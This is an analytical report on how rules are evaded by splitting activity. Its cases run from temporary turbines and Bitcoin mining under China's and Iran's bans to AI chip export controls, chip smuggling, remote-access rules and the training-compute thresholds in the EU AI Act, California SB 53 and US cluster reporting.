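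If a time limit restarts with every new turbine, an operator can replace each turbine after eleven months and run a power plant permanently. In January 2026, EPA created a category of temporary turbines with a limit of 24 months (EPA, 2026). A turbine that stays longer loses its temporary status for the whole period, including the first 24 months. According to the law firm Clark Hill, the rule also bars operators from replacing one temporary turbine with another to restart the limit. The rule still lets a hospital or factory use a rented turbine for a few months under lighter emission standards, but makes it harder to run a permanent plant under the same allowance.

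The same rule could allow another exemption. If EPA adopts emission standards for portable turbines as "nonroad engines", a class that includes construction machinery, turbines certified to those standards would no longer count as part of a stationary source. Frantz Ward's *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as "Mobile Sources"* (2026) reported in May that the agency was considering such a change. Manufacturers would then have to meet limits for each machine, but an operator could run dozens of certified turbines at one site without adding their emissions together, and would have good reason to leave them on their trailers.

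## Bitcoin mining under bans and licences

xAI needed so many turbines at one site because it had gathered its AI chips there. Bitcoin miners also run computers that use a great deal of electricity, but they lose little by scattering them. China banned mining in 2021 and Iran required a licence for it, and in both countries some miners kept working out of officials' sight.

### How miners divide the work

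Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users keep a shared record of payments. Miners compete to add each new batch of payments, called a block. A mining machine puts the batch and a trial number through a fixed formula and checks whether the result is below a target. If it isn't, the machine tries another number. The first miner to succeed earns new bitcoins, and the network adjusts the target so that somebody succeeds about every ten minutes.

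A failed guess doesn't help with the next one, so the machines don't need one another's results. On average, a miner's share of the blocks equals its share of the network's guesses. If a thousand machines each make a millionth of the guesses, they win about one block in a thousand between them, whether they stand in one hall or in a thousand sheds. Most small miners join a pool, whose server assigns work to each machine and divides the earnings. The messages are small enough for an ordinary internet connection.

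Distance reduces earnings slightly, because a miner who hears late about a new block wastes effort on the old one, and a miner who announces a block late may lose the reward to a rival. If messages took a second longer in each direction, about two seconds in every 600, or 0.3 percent of earnings, would be at risk. J in the earlier inequality is therefore close to zero. S is larger, because a big site can share staff and bargain for cheap power.

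### China's share falls to zero and comes back

Vice Premier Liu He announced the crackdown in May 2021 (Fortune, 2021). The government's reasons were financial stability and saving energy, according to Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025). The ban had no size threshold, so dividing a site gave its owner no legal protection and only made the machines harder to find.

Mining capacity is usually measured by hashrate, the number of guesses per second. The unit is the exahash per second (EH/s), a billion billion guesses per second. The table gives Cambridge University's estimates of China's share. The first two come from Rauchs (2021), *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, the June figure from CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022), and the rest from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

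| Month | China's estimated share of world hashrate |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46.0% |
| June 2021 | 34.3% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that the centre estimated each country's share of mining indirectly. A few pools looked up the internet addresses from which their members connected and reported totals for each country. These pools had only 32 to 38 percent of the world's hashrate, and the centre assumed that other miners had the same geographical spread. Miners could also disguise their location with a VPN, which routes their connection through a computer elsewhere. The data attributed 3 percent of world mining to Germany and 2 percent to Ireland, though the centre knew of no meaningful mining in either country.

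The centre doubted that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in China within a month. It thought many had kept working through the summer behind foreign addresses, then grown confident enough to use Chinese ones. Its figures support this. They imply that the world total rose by 16 EH/s between August and September, from about 121 to 137, while China's reported capacity rose by 30. Reported capacity elsewhere must therefore have fallen by 14 EH/s. Miners elsewhere are unlikely to have switched off that much, since Kazakhstan's capacity was still growing and America's rose strongly between August and January. So nearly half of China's apparent return, and perhaps more, was probably machines that had never stopped. The calculation is rough because it depends on the same sample of pools.

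The location data, which Bitcoin Magazine dismisses as unreliable, can't be trusted for any single month, and the zeros for July and August are almost certainly wrong. VPN use makes the later figure of a fifth more likely to be too low than too high, because miners in China had a reason to appear foreign and few foreign miners had a reason to appear Chinese. However, the sample could make the figure too high, since most of the pools had started in China and might have had more Chinese members than their rivals.

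### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Cambridge's map stops in January 2022. The *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, by Neumueller, Pieters and colleagues, describes its later survey of 49 mining firms, but this does not fill the gap. CoinGeek points out that the survey has no data on China's share and that American firms were much more likely to take part.

The main current source is Hashrate Index, owned by the mining-services company Luxor. It combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the use of their software, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*. A VPN affects only the pool data. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China at 14.1 percent of global hashrate late that year, or about 145 EH/s. Another data firm, CryptoQuant, gave a higher range of 15 to 20 percent in November 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, Hashrate Index's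 estimate was 12.2 percent, or 115 EH/s (Philpot, 2026, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*).

China's share is about half what it was in January 2022, but its estimated capacity of 115 EH/s is almost four times the 30 EH/s of September 2021. The number of machines has grown less, because newer ones guess faster. According to Philpot's update for the second quarter, modern machines use 14 to 17 joules of electricity per trillion guesses, and old ones use 25 or more. At 15 to 25 joules, 115 EH/s needs about 1.7 to 2.9 gigawatts, more than the 1.2-gigawatt power plant SpaceXAI was building for its AI chips could supply.

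Bitcoin mining in China is probably not all hidden in sheds. A miner in Xinjiang, in China's far west, told Reuters that much of the region's energy could not be sent elsewhere and that new mining projects were under construction, according to Unlock Blockchain. This construction suggests that some local officials tolerate mining, and miners who face little enforcement have less need to scatter their machines. When the authorities acted in Xinjiang in December 2025, Hashrate Index's estimate for China fell by about 13 percent in a quarter. Philpot thinks that miners moved rather than left the business.

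### Iran's licences and subsidised power

Iran licensed mining but charged licensed miners more than the subsidised price for electricity, so anyone who could get subsidised power had a reason to mine without a licence. The government also suspended mining for four months from May 2021 and again that December, according to CryptoRank. Cambridge estimated Iran's share of world hashrate at 4.6 percent in April 2021, 3.1 percent in August, during the first suspension, and 0.1 percent in January 2022. As in China, some of the fall may have been due to miners hiding their addresses. Luxor estimated Iran's capacity at about 8 EH/s in late 2025.

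Electricity use is the most obvious sign of a small mining site. At 15 joules per trillion guesses, a machine that makes 200 trillion guesses a second draws 3 kilowatts (200 × 15 = 3,000 watts). That is 72 kilowatt-hours a day, more than most homes use, and nearly all of it turns into heat. Unlike a household's demand, the machine's hardly changes between day and night. A grid company with good meters can look for this high, steady demand.

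Miners can hide their electricity use. A factory that already uses a lot of power can hide a few dozen machines in its ordinary demand. An illegal connection can bypass the meter, and to find one, the grid company has to compare the power it sends to a district with the total its meters record. Miners who generate their own power leave no trace on the grid. The Cambridge researchers list off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites among the main ways Chinese miners avoided discovery.

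By June 2026 the Iranian authorities were also offering rewards for tips about unauthorised mining (Combs, 2026, *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn*). On 2 December parliament approved the first article of a bill against mining with unauthorised electricity, gas or other fuel. The penalties are damages of two to four times the value of the energy, confiscation of the equipment and possible prison for repeat offenders, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (2026, *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей*).

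How much the damages deter unlicensed mining will depend on the price officials use to value the energy. If a licensed miner pays 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, for example, an unlicensed miner who pays the subsidised price of 1 cent saves 4 cents.

| Price used to value the energy | Maximum damages per kilowatt-hour | Chance of being caught at which damages cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised, 1 cent | 4 cents | 100% |
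| Licensed, 5 cents | 20 cents | 20% |

At the subsidised price, even a miner who was certain to be caught would only break even on electricity, so confiscation would have to provide most of the deterrence.

Osman Salari, a member of parliament, told colleagues that mining equipment uses as much power in an hour as 440 homes in Tehran. That could describe a site with dozens of machines, but not a single machine, whose 3 kilowatts would give each of 440 homes only about 7 watts. Sites of that size are the ones electricity records should reveal most easily.

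Philpot attributes the latest fall in Iranian mining, from about 9 EH/s to 2, to the American and Israeli strikes of February 2026, which damaged the power supply. Enforcement had little to do with the fall. Part of the Iranian industry also has links to the state, so the total does not measure illegal mining. Venezuela reaffirmed a complete ban in May 2026, and its estimated capacity then rose from 5 to 6 EH/s. A local specialist told Luxor that the state runs most of that capacity.

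### Closures and moves abroad

China's ban shut large mining sites. Fortune reported that 26 major mining centres closed in Sichuan, and that by industry analysts' estimates more than 70 percent of the country's capacity went offline in one week of June 2021. The drop in the network's total hashrate also indicates that many machines stopped. Anyone can estimate this total from how quickly miners find blocks, so a VPN cannot disguise it. It fell by 38 percent, according to The Ghana Report's *US leads Bitcoin mining as China ban takes effect*, before recovering by 20 percent over July and August. By late December it had almost returned to its level before the ban.

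Much of the capacity moved abroad. Chinese miners already knew how to move machines, because many took them from Xinjiang to Sichuan each rainy season for the cheap hydropower. Mathis (2021) reports in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world’s #1 Bitcoin miner* that America's share of world mining rose from 16.8 percent in April to 35.4 percent by the end of August. Some of that gain may have been machines in China using American IP addresses. But American capacity kept growing after Chinese machines reappeared in the data, from 43 EH/s in August to 71 in January.

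The ban also raised miners' costs. Machines earned nothing while their owners shipped them and looked for new sites. Owners who stayed in China had to either risk confiscation or give up the savings from running many machines in one large hall.

Whether China's ban succeeded depends on its aim. A government that wants to save electricity at home gains when miners leave, even if they carry on elsewhere. Kazakhstan took in many of them, then suffered power shortages, raised its taxes on mining and began its own crackdown on unregistered miners. But the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance cites research which found that the ban made Bitcoin's emissions worse, partly because miners lost access to Chinese hydropower.

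### Why AI training is harder to scatter

A model's parameters are the numbers that determine its output, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts them in many thousands of small steps. In a common method, each machine has a copy of the model and repeats three operations:

1. It works through its own portion of the data and calculates how each parameter should change.
2. It exchanges these changes with the other machines, and they average them.
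3. It applies the average to its copy and begins the next portion.

As an equation, with N machines:

w(t+1) = w(t) − r × [g1(w(t)) + ... + gN(w(t))] / N

Here w(t) is the set of parameters at step t, g1 to gN are the changes the machines calculate, and r controls the size of the adjustment. Every machine needs w(t) before it can start, and w(t) contains the results of all the other machines from the previous step. A mining machine, however, can make its next guess without knowing what any other machine has tried.

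The amount of data exchanged is also very large. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and each change takes two bytes, so a full set of changes is 200 gigabytes. Suppose also that each machine calculates for 10 seconds per step and then sends one full set.

| Connection | Time to send 200 gigabytes | Share of time spent calculating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second (fast home or office line) | 1,600 seconds | 0.6% |
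| 400 gigabits a second (data-centre link) | 4 seconds | 71% |

Real systems do better by calculating and sending at the same time. But the largest models do not fit on one machine, so developers also split the model across machines, which must then exchange intermediate results within every step. Developers can reduce the traffic by exchanging results less often, as INTELLECT-1 did, so J for training is high but not prohibitive.

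Losing a site also disrupts a training run more than it disrupts mining. If a miner has a thousand small sites and inspectors find a tenth of them in a year, the other 900 continue to earn. If a developer divides a training run among seven sites and needs all of them, a 10 percent chance of discovery at each leaves only a 48 percent chance that the run will finish undisturbed (0.9 to the seventh power). The developer could restart from a saved copy, but would have to replace the lost chips or continue more slowly. The discovery might also lead inspectors to the other sites, since the sites have to stay in contact with each other.

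Running a finished model is more like mining than training one is. Each user's request is separate, so an operator can spread the work over many sites, as long as each site has enough memory for the whole model.

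## AI chip export controls since 2022

AI training depends on fast links between chips, and in October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of chips that combined high speed with such links. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded with versions for China that had slower links. Officials have since changed what they measure and which countries the rules cover. In November 2026 they limited the computing power that foreign data centres can rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

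### From whole computers to single chips

The older rules assessed complete computers, whereas a control on chips applies however the owner arranges them. Chip controls fail if ordinary products can replace the controlled chips, as they could in the 1990s, but the best AI chips come from a much narrower supply chain.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) said it wanted to stop China from using these chips to develop weapons and surveillance systems. When companies asked for more time to prepare for such rules, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers.

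The 2022 rule still covered some complete machines, because it restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform at least 100,000 trillion high-precision operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet, about half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool. An equally fast system in a larger space fell outside the definition, which gave owners a reason to spread out their racks.

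### Slower links for the Chinese market

Under the 2022 test, a chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number, was at least 4,800
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions.

Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. The company then developed the A800 and H800 to comply with the rule, according to Export Compliance Daily. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the limit on data transfer between chips. The A800 calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second.

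The earlier training example suggests that the A800's slower data transfer might delay a developer only slightly. Each machine calculated for 10 seconds and then sent 200 gigabytes. If each machine were a single chip, an A100 could send the data in 0.67 seconds (at 300 gigabytes a second in one direction) and an A800 in 1 second. A full step would take 11 seconds on the A800 instead of 10.7 on the A100, or about 3 percent longer. Developers who split a model across many chips exchange data more often and would lose more time, but the A800 was still a close substitute for the restricted A100.

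### Processing power per square millimetre

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links and adopted two new measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density (PD).

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

PD = TPP / die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second. The formula doubles it because each step is two operations. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The A800 can perform 156 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, and its die measures 826 square millimetres, so:

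TPP = 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

PD = 4,992 / 826 = 6.04

Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) gives the new thresholds. An AI chip needed a licence for export to China, which BIS would normally refuse, if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Dropping the condition on links was enough to restrict the A800, because its TPP was already above 4,800, although officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800.

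The density threshold was more useful against splitting. BIS said this threshold would prevent buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" with the same combined power. The table shows what would happen if a manufacturer divided the A800's circuits and area equally among smaller chips.

| Design | TPP per chip | Die area (mm²) | Density | Above the thresholds? |
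|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Yes |
| Three chips | 1,664 | 275 | 6.04 | Yes |
| Four chips | 1,248 | 207 | 6.04 | No |

Splitting a chip leaves its density unchanged, so the manufacturer gains nothing until each piece has a TPP below 1,600. The buyer then has to join four times as many chips. The manufacturer could instead spread the circuits over more silicon, but to stay below the density threshold, a chip with a TPP of 4,700 would need a die of more than 794 square millimetres, close to the largest that factories can normally print. Shearman's *US Clarifies Strengthens Restrictions on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023) explains that, because manufacturers cut chips from wafers of fixed size, the threshold also limits how much computing power they can get from each wafer without a licence.

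Exporters had to notify BIS about chips just below these thresholds, and the government then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence, according to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*. Nvidia's next main chip for China, the H20, had a density of about 2.9. Exporters had to notify BIS about a chip of that density only if its TPP was 2,400 or more, and the H20's was 2,368. Neither measure counts memory, and the H20 had more of it than Nvidia's much faster H100, which made it useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well.

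The 2023 rule also required licences for sales to more countries from which buyers might send chips on to China. Suppliers also needed a licence to sell to a company anywhere in the world if that company or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS wanted to prevent Chinese companies from training models on their own servers abroad. Because this requirement depended on formal ownership, it covered a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore but not an independent Singaporean company that rented chips to Chinese customers.

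### The diffusion rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to regulate the whole world market for advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published that January, required a licence to send them to any country, with exceptions and caps that divided countries into three groups. The agency cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was necessary.

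| Group | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners | Japan, Britain, Taiwan | Exempt from licensing under security conditions |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, United Arab Emirates | National caps, generally equal to about 50,000 H100 chips for 2025 to 2027 |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | China, Iran | Licences normally refused |

Each recipient in the middle group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and these small orders did not count towards the national cap. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit was equivalent to roughly 1,700 of them. Exporters had to count a recipient's total for the year against the limit, so a buyer could not avoid it by splitting a large order into several small ones, but might have done so by ordering through several companies. A buyer who wanted 10,000 H100s in a year would have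 needed six companies (10,000 / 1,700 = 5.9), and the government would have had to discover that they were connected.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, so nobody learned how well this approach would work. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that industry and American allies had protested. BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026.

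### Resellers, shell companies and third countries

The criminal cases resemble IBM's sale to Arzamas-16 more than splitting. There was no small-order allowance for exporting restricted chips to China, so dividing a shipment gave no legal protection, and sellers instead concealed the buyer or the destination.

In October 2025 Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. The Justice Department said they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They alleged that the group had bought chips through a sham real-estate company and that 400 A100s had reached China before investigators stopped two more shipments.

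Singapore had charged three men with fraud that February, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Prosecutors valued the transactions at $390 million. A government minister said that the servers, which might have contained Nvidia chips, had gone on to Malaysia, and that officials did not know whether they had stayed there.

Nvidia long denied that chip smuggling was a problem. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion and that one of the company's systems weighed nearly two tonnes. But on 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

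Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators have found, and estimates of the total vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that is about 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. Both estimates could be roughly right, because the first covers only 2024 and the second is a running total.

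SemiAnalysis relies partly on private data, but its public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of this gap could come from legal trade, because China records imports by where they were made, Taiwan records exports by where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers.

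Prices are better evidence. The figures for Indonesia and Malaysia imply an average of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. Nanos and colleagues value the suspicious trade at at least about $11 billion in 2026. At those prices, that is 24,000 to 31,000 servers, or roughly 200,000 to 250,000 chips if each server holds eight. But a high price does not prove that a shipment was illegal, because by then the United States was licensing some sales of powerful chips to China.

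### Licensed sales of the H200

On 13 January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China and began to judge them case by case. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 2023 threshold. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, describe the conditions:

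- the sales must not materially delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers
- total shipments to China may not exceed 50 percent of equivalent shipments to users in the United States
- the seller must identify the users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access
- the chips must pass through an American testing laboratory, which allows the government to charge a 25 percent tariff.

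The second condition caps the total a country can receive, which the supercomputer rules of the 1990s never did. The cap is generous, though. Some researchers estimated that it would allow Chinese companies to buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that China's factories were expected to make in 2026.

The conditions on users are harder to enforce because, once chips are in China, a buyer can pass them to someone else and American officials have little power to check. Tang and Tran also note that Beijing can limit the sales. It reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio, and told companies not to buy foreign chips unless they had to.

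### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent time on one in another country. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy chips lawfully and rent them to a company that could not buy them itself.

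BIS narrowed this exception on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires an exporter to obtain a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide computing power totalling more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. The rule also applies to a data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips, and existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users of online shops and social media.

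Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s. Running for 100 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed, these chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than four times the training compute of BLOOM. SpaceXAI was nearing about 1,900 times as many processors.

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describe these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, including over digital links. This reverses the approach of the 1990s, when computers on an office network did not count as one machine. The rule should catch training runs split across sites more easily than finished models running at many sites, because the links that training needs may make the sites count as one.

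Compute structuring, in which a customer rents below the threshold from several providers, remains possible. Before the rule appeared, Tang and Tran reported that several members of their working group thought that if a developer could divide a run among ten clusters, regulators might need a threshold ten times lower than the run they wanted to catch. Cloud companies would then have to compare the behaviour, payments and identities of many more customers, most of them harmless. Other members replied that ordinary research uses so little computing power that a well-chosen threshold could still exempt it.

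The rule immediately affected companies that serve Chinese customers. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that Nvidia had told its customers they could face lawsuits. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that BIS had also begun to require licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Secretary judged that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

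Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS legal authority over cloud computing, but the bill had not become law by early December 2026.

### Checking where a chip is

Another bill, the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. Nvidia has developed software that can report the country in which some of its newer chips are running. The company says it cannot use the software to switch off a chip.

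Tang and Tran report that early versions of location checking were accurate only to within a few hundred miles. That is too imprecise near a border. Hanoi, for example, is only about 100 miles from China. But investigators have far too many chips to inspect, and even a rough signal could help them identify which have stopped reporting or appeared in the wrong region. Location checks would do little against remote access, because a rented chip stays where its owner said it would be.

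### Scarcity, leakage and substitution

In November 2026 the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips in China reached $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Renting chips abroad and buying permitted ones had both become harder, and Nvidia had set its overseas cloud partners a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese business. Buyers would not pay that much if they could easily get chips legally, so the controls were evidently restricting supply. But the price does not show how much supply the controls had cut off, because demand for AI chips was also growing.

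If SemiAnalysis is right, China had obtained more restricted Nvidia chips than the number of comparable chips its own factories would make in 2026. Tang and Tran's figures imply that domestic output would be less than half a million. Smuggling on that scale would have greatly weakened the controls. But SpaceXAI alone was approaching a larger number of processors than the entire estimated leak, so China could have received all those chips and still had far less total compute than the United States.

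Critics also argue that the controls push China to replace American chips. The H200 decision offers some evidence, because one of its stated aims was to keep Chinese companies using American designs. Tang and Tran found no sign that it had changed China's drive for self-sufficiency, and thought Beijing might use the imports to relieve shortages while its own industry grew. They also warned that closer monitoring of users could give China another reason to rely on its own chips. Tighter controls may therefore speed up substitution, but relaxing them in 2026 does not seem to have slowed it.

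## Thresholds on AI training runs and computing clusters

Export controls restrict who can buy or rent advanced chips. The European Union and California have also set thresholds for training runs, which apply even to companies that can buy all the chips they want. Neither law requires a licence, but a developer above the threshold has to assess the dangers of its model and report or publish information about it.

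Both laws count the total number of operations in training. In 2023 the US government also set a threshold for clusters, which counted how fast a set of joined computers could work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula that connects the two quantities:

training compute = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed the developer achieves. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 percent of the peak, training would take this long:

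| Cluster | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 29 days | 293 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 293 days | 8 years |

A developer can therefore stay below a cluster threshold by using fewer chips for longer, but the total number of operations stays the same.

### What the EU adds together

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced and poses a "systemic risk". The model's provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers allocate chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts.

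The total covers every stage that improves the model, with some exceptions.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Main training run and fine-tuning (later training that adapts the model) | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data (training material produced by a model), even if the developer discards it | Generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a larger "parent" model whose output teaches this one, a method called distillation |

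If a developer trains five models with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and merges them, the merged model counts as 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. Spreading the work over several data centres or cloud companies does not lower the total, because the rule counts all the compute used to make a model, wherever it was done.

Distillation is the largest exception. Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a parent model and 4 × 10²⁴ on a smaller one that learns from it. The smaller model is below the threshold, although it could not exist without the parent. The parent is above the threshold, but its developer has duties for it only if it reaches the European market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that can include internal use if it is essential to a service the company offers to others. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact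 match those of the most advanced models. This power helps guard against splitting, because a developer can reduce the official compute total without making the model less capable.

Adding up compute across companies is harder. When several companies build a model together, the provider is typically the project's coordinator, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields. A company that adapts somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, that means more than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission set this level high so that most companies could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties.

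Developers report the figures themselves, and Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check them. Estimates may also be wrong by up to 30 percent, so a developer could honestly report 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵.

The threshold may also be out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to that. The supercomputer threshold had the same problem in 1993, when ordinary workstations exceeded it.

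### California's larger threshold

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025) counts operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. Unlike the EU guidelines, it does not specifically mention synthetic data or merged models.

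All developers above the threshold must publish basic information about a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send summaries to the state describing the risks from using their models internally. The revenue test includes affiliates (companies under common control), so a large company cannot avoid the stricter duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

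The act adds affiliates' revenue together, but its compute test has no such provision. Suppose two sister companies each contribute 6 × 10²⁵ operations to one model. The total, 1.2 × 10²⁶, is above the threshold. However, the act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so each company could argue that it had used too little to qualify. A court might reject that argument as contrary to the law's purpose, but legislators could have prevented it by adding affiliates' compute together too.

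California must review these definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The review has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it.

### The American cluster threshold

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Ansari gives the threshold as 10²⁰ operations a second, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second. Reaching 10²⁰ operations a second takes about 100,000 H100s, which could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a month.

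In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required developers and cluster owners to report every quarter on their activities and their plans for the next six months. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed, so it could not have escaped scrutiny by shrinking briefly. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the proposed thresholds as 10²⁶ operations for models and, for clusters, 10²⁰ operations a second with links of 300 gigabits a second. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2024), noted that the link speed was higher than in the order. The proposed rule would therefore have excluded a cluster with 200-gigabit links that the order would have covered.

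Because a cluster had to meet both conditions, an owner could avoid reporting by using slower links, as Nvidia did with the A800. An owner could also build two clusters of 60,000 H100s each and connect them with links slower than the threshold. The export rule of November 2026 is stricter in this respect, because it adds up the capacity of linked data centres.

The cluster threshold was little tested before President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 order, E.O. 14409, which expands voluntary government oversight of advanced models but does not require licences or approval before release.

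### Which rule each kind of splitting affects

| What the developer does | Effect on total training compute | Effect on capacity per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Trains for longer on fewer chips | None | Falls |
| Spreads one run over several sites | None, or a small rise from lost efficiency | Falls |
| Rents from several cloud companies | None, but each company sees only part | Falls |
| Divides training into stages | None if the law adds the stages together | None |
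| Distils a larger model | Falls if the law excludes the parent | None while training the parent |
| Uses more compute after training | Can fall | Depends on how the model runs |

A rule on total training compute is therefore harder to avoid by splitting than a rule on cluster size, but regulators cannot see total compute from outside the way they can see a large building full of chips. The two rules work better together, since regulators could use cluster reports to identify which developers have enough chips to cross the training threshold.

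### From bank deposits to cloud accounts

Lawmakers could make it an offence to divide a training run in order to avoid a threshold, just as American law prohibits "structuring", or splitting cash deposits to avoid reporting requirements. This would add little to a law that counts the whole run, because a developer who hid part of it would already be breaking the reporting rule. It would matter more where a rule applies to each cluster or cloud account separately, since each part of a divided run might then be lawful on its own.

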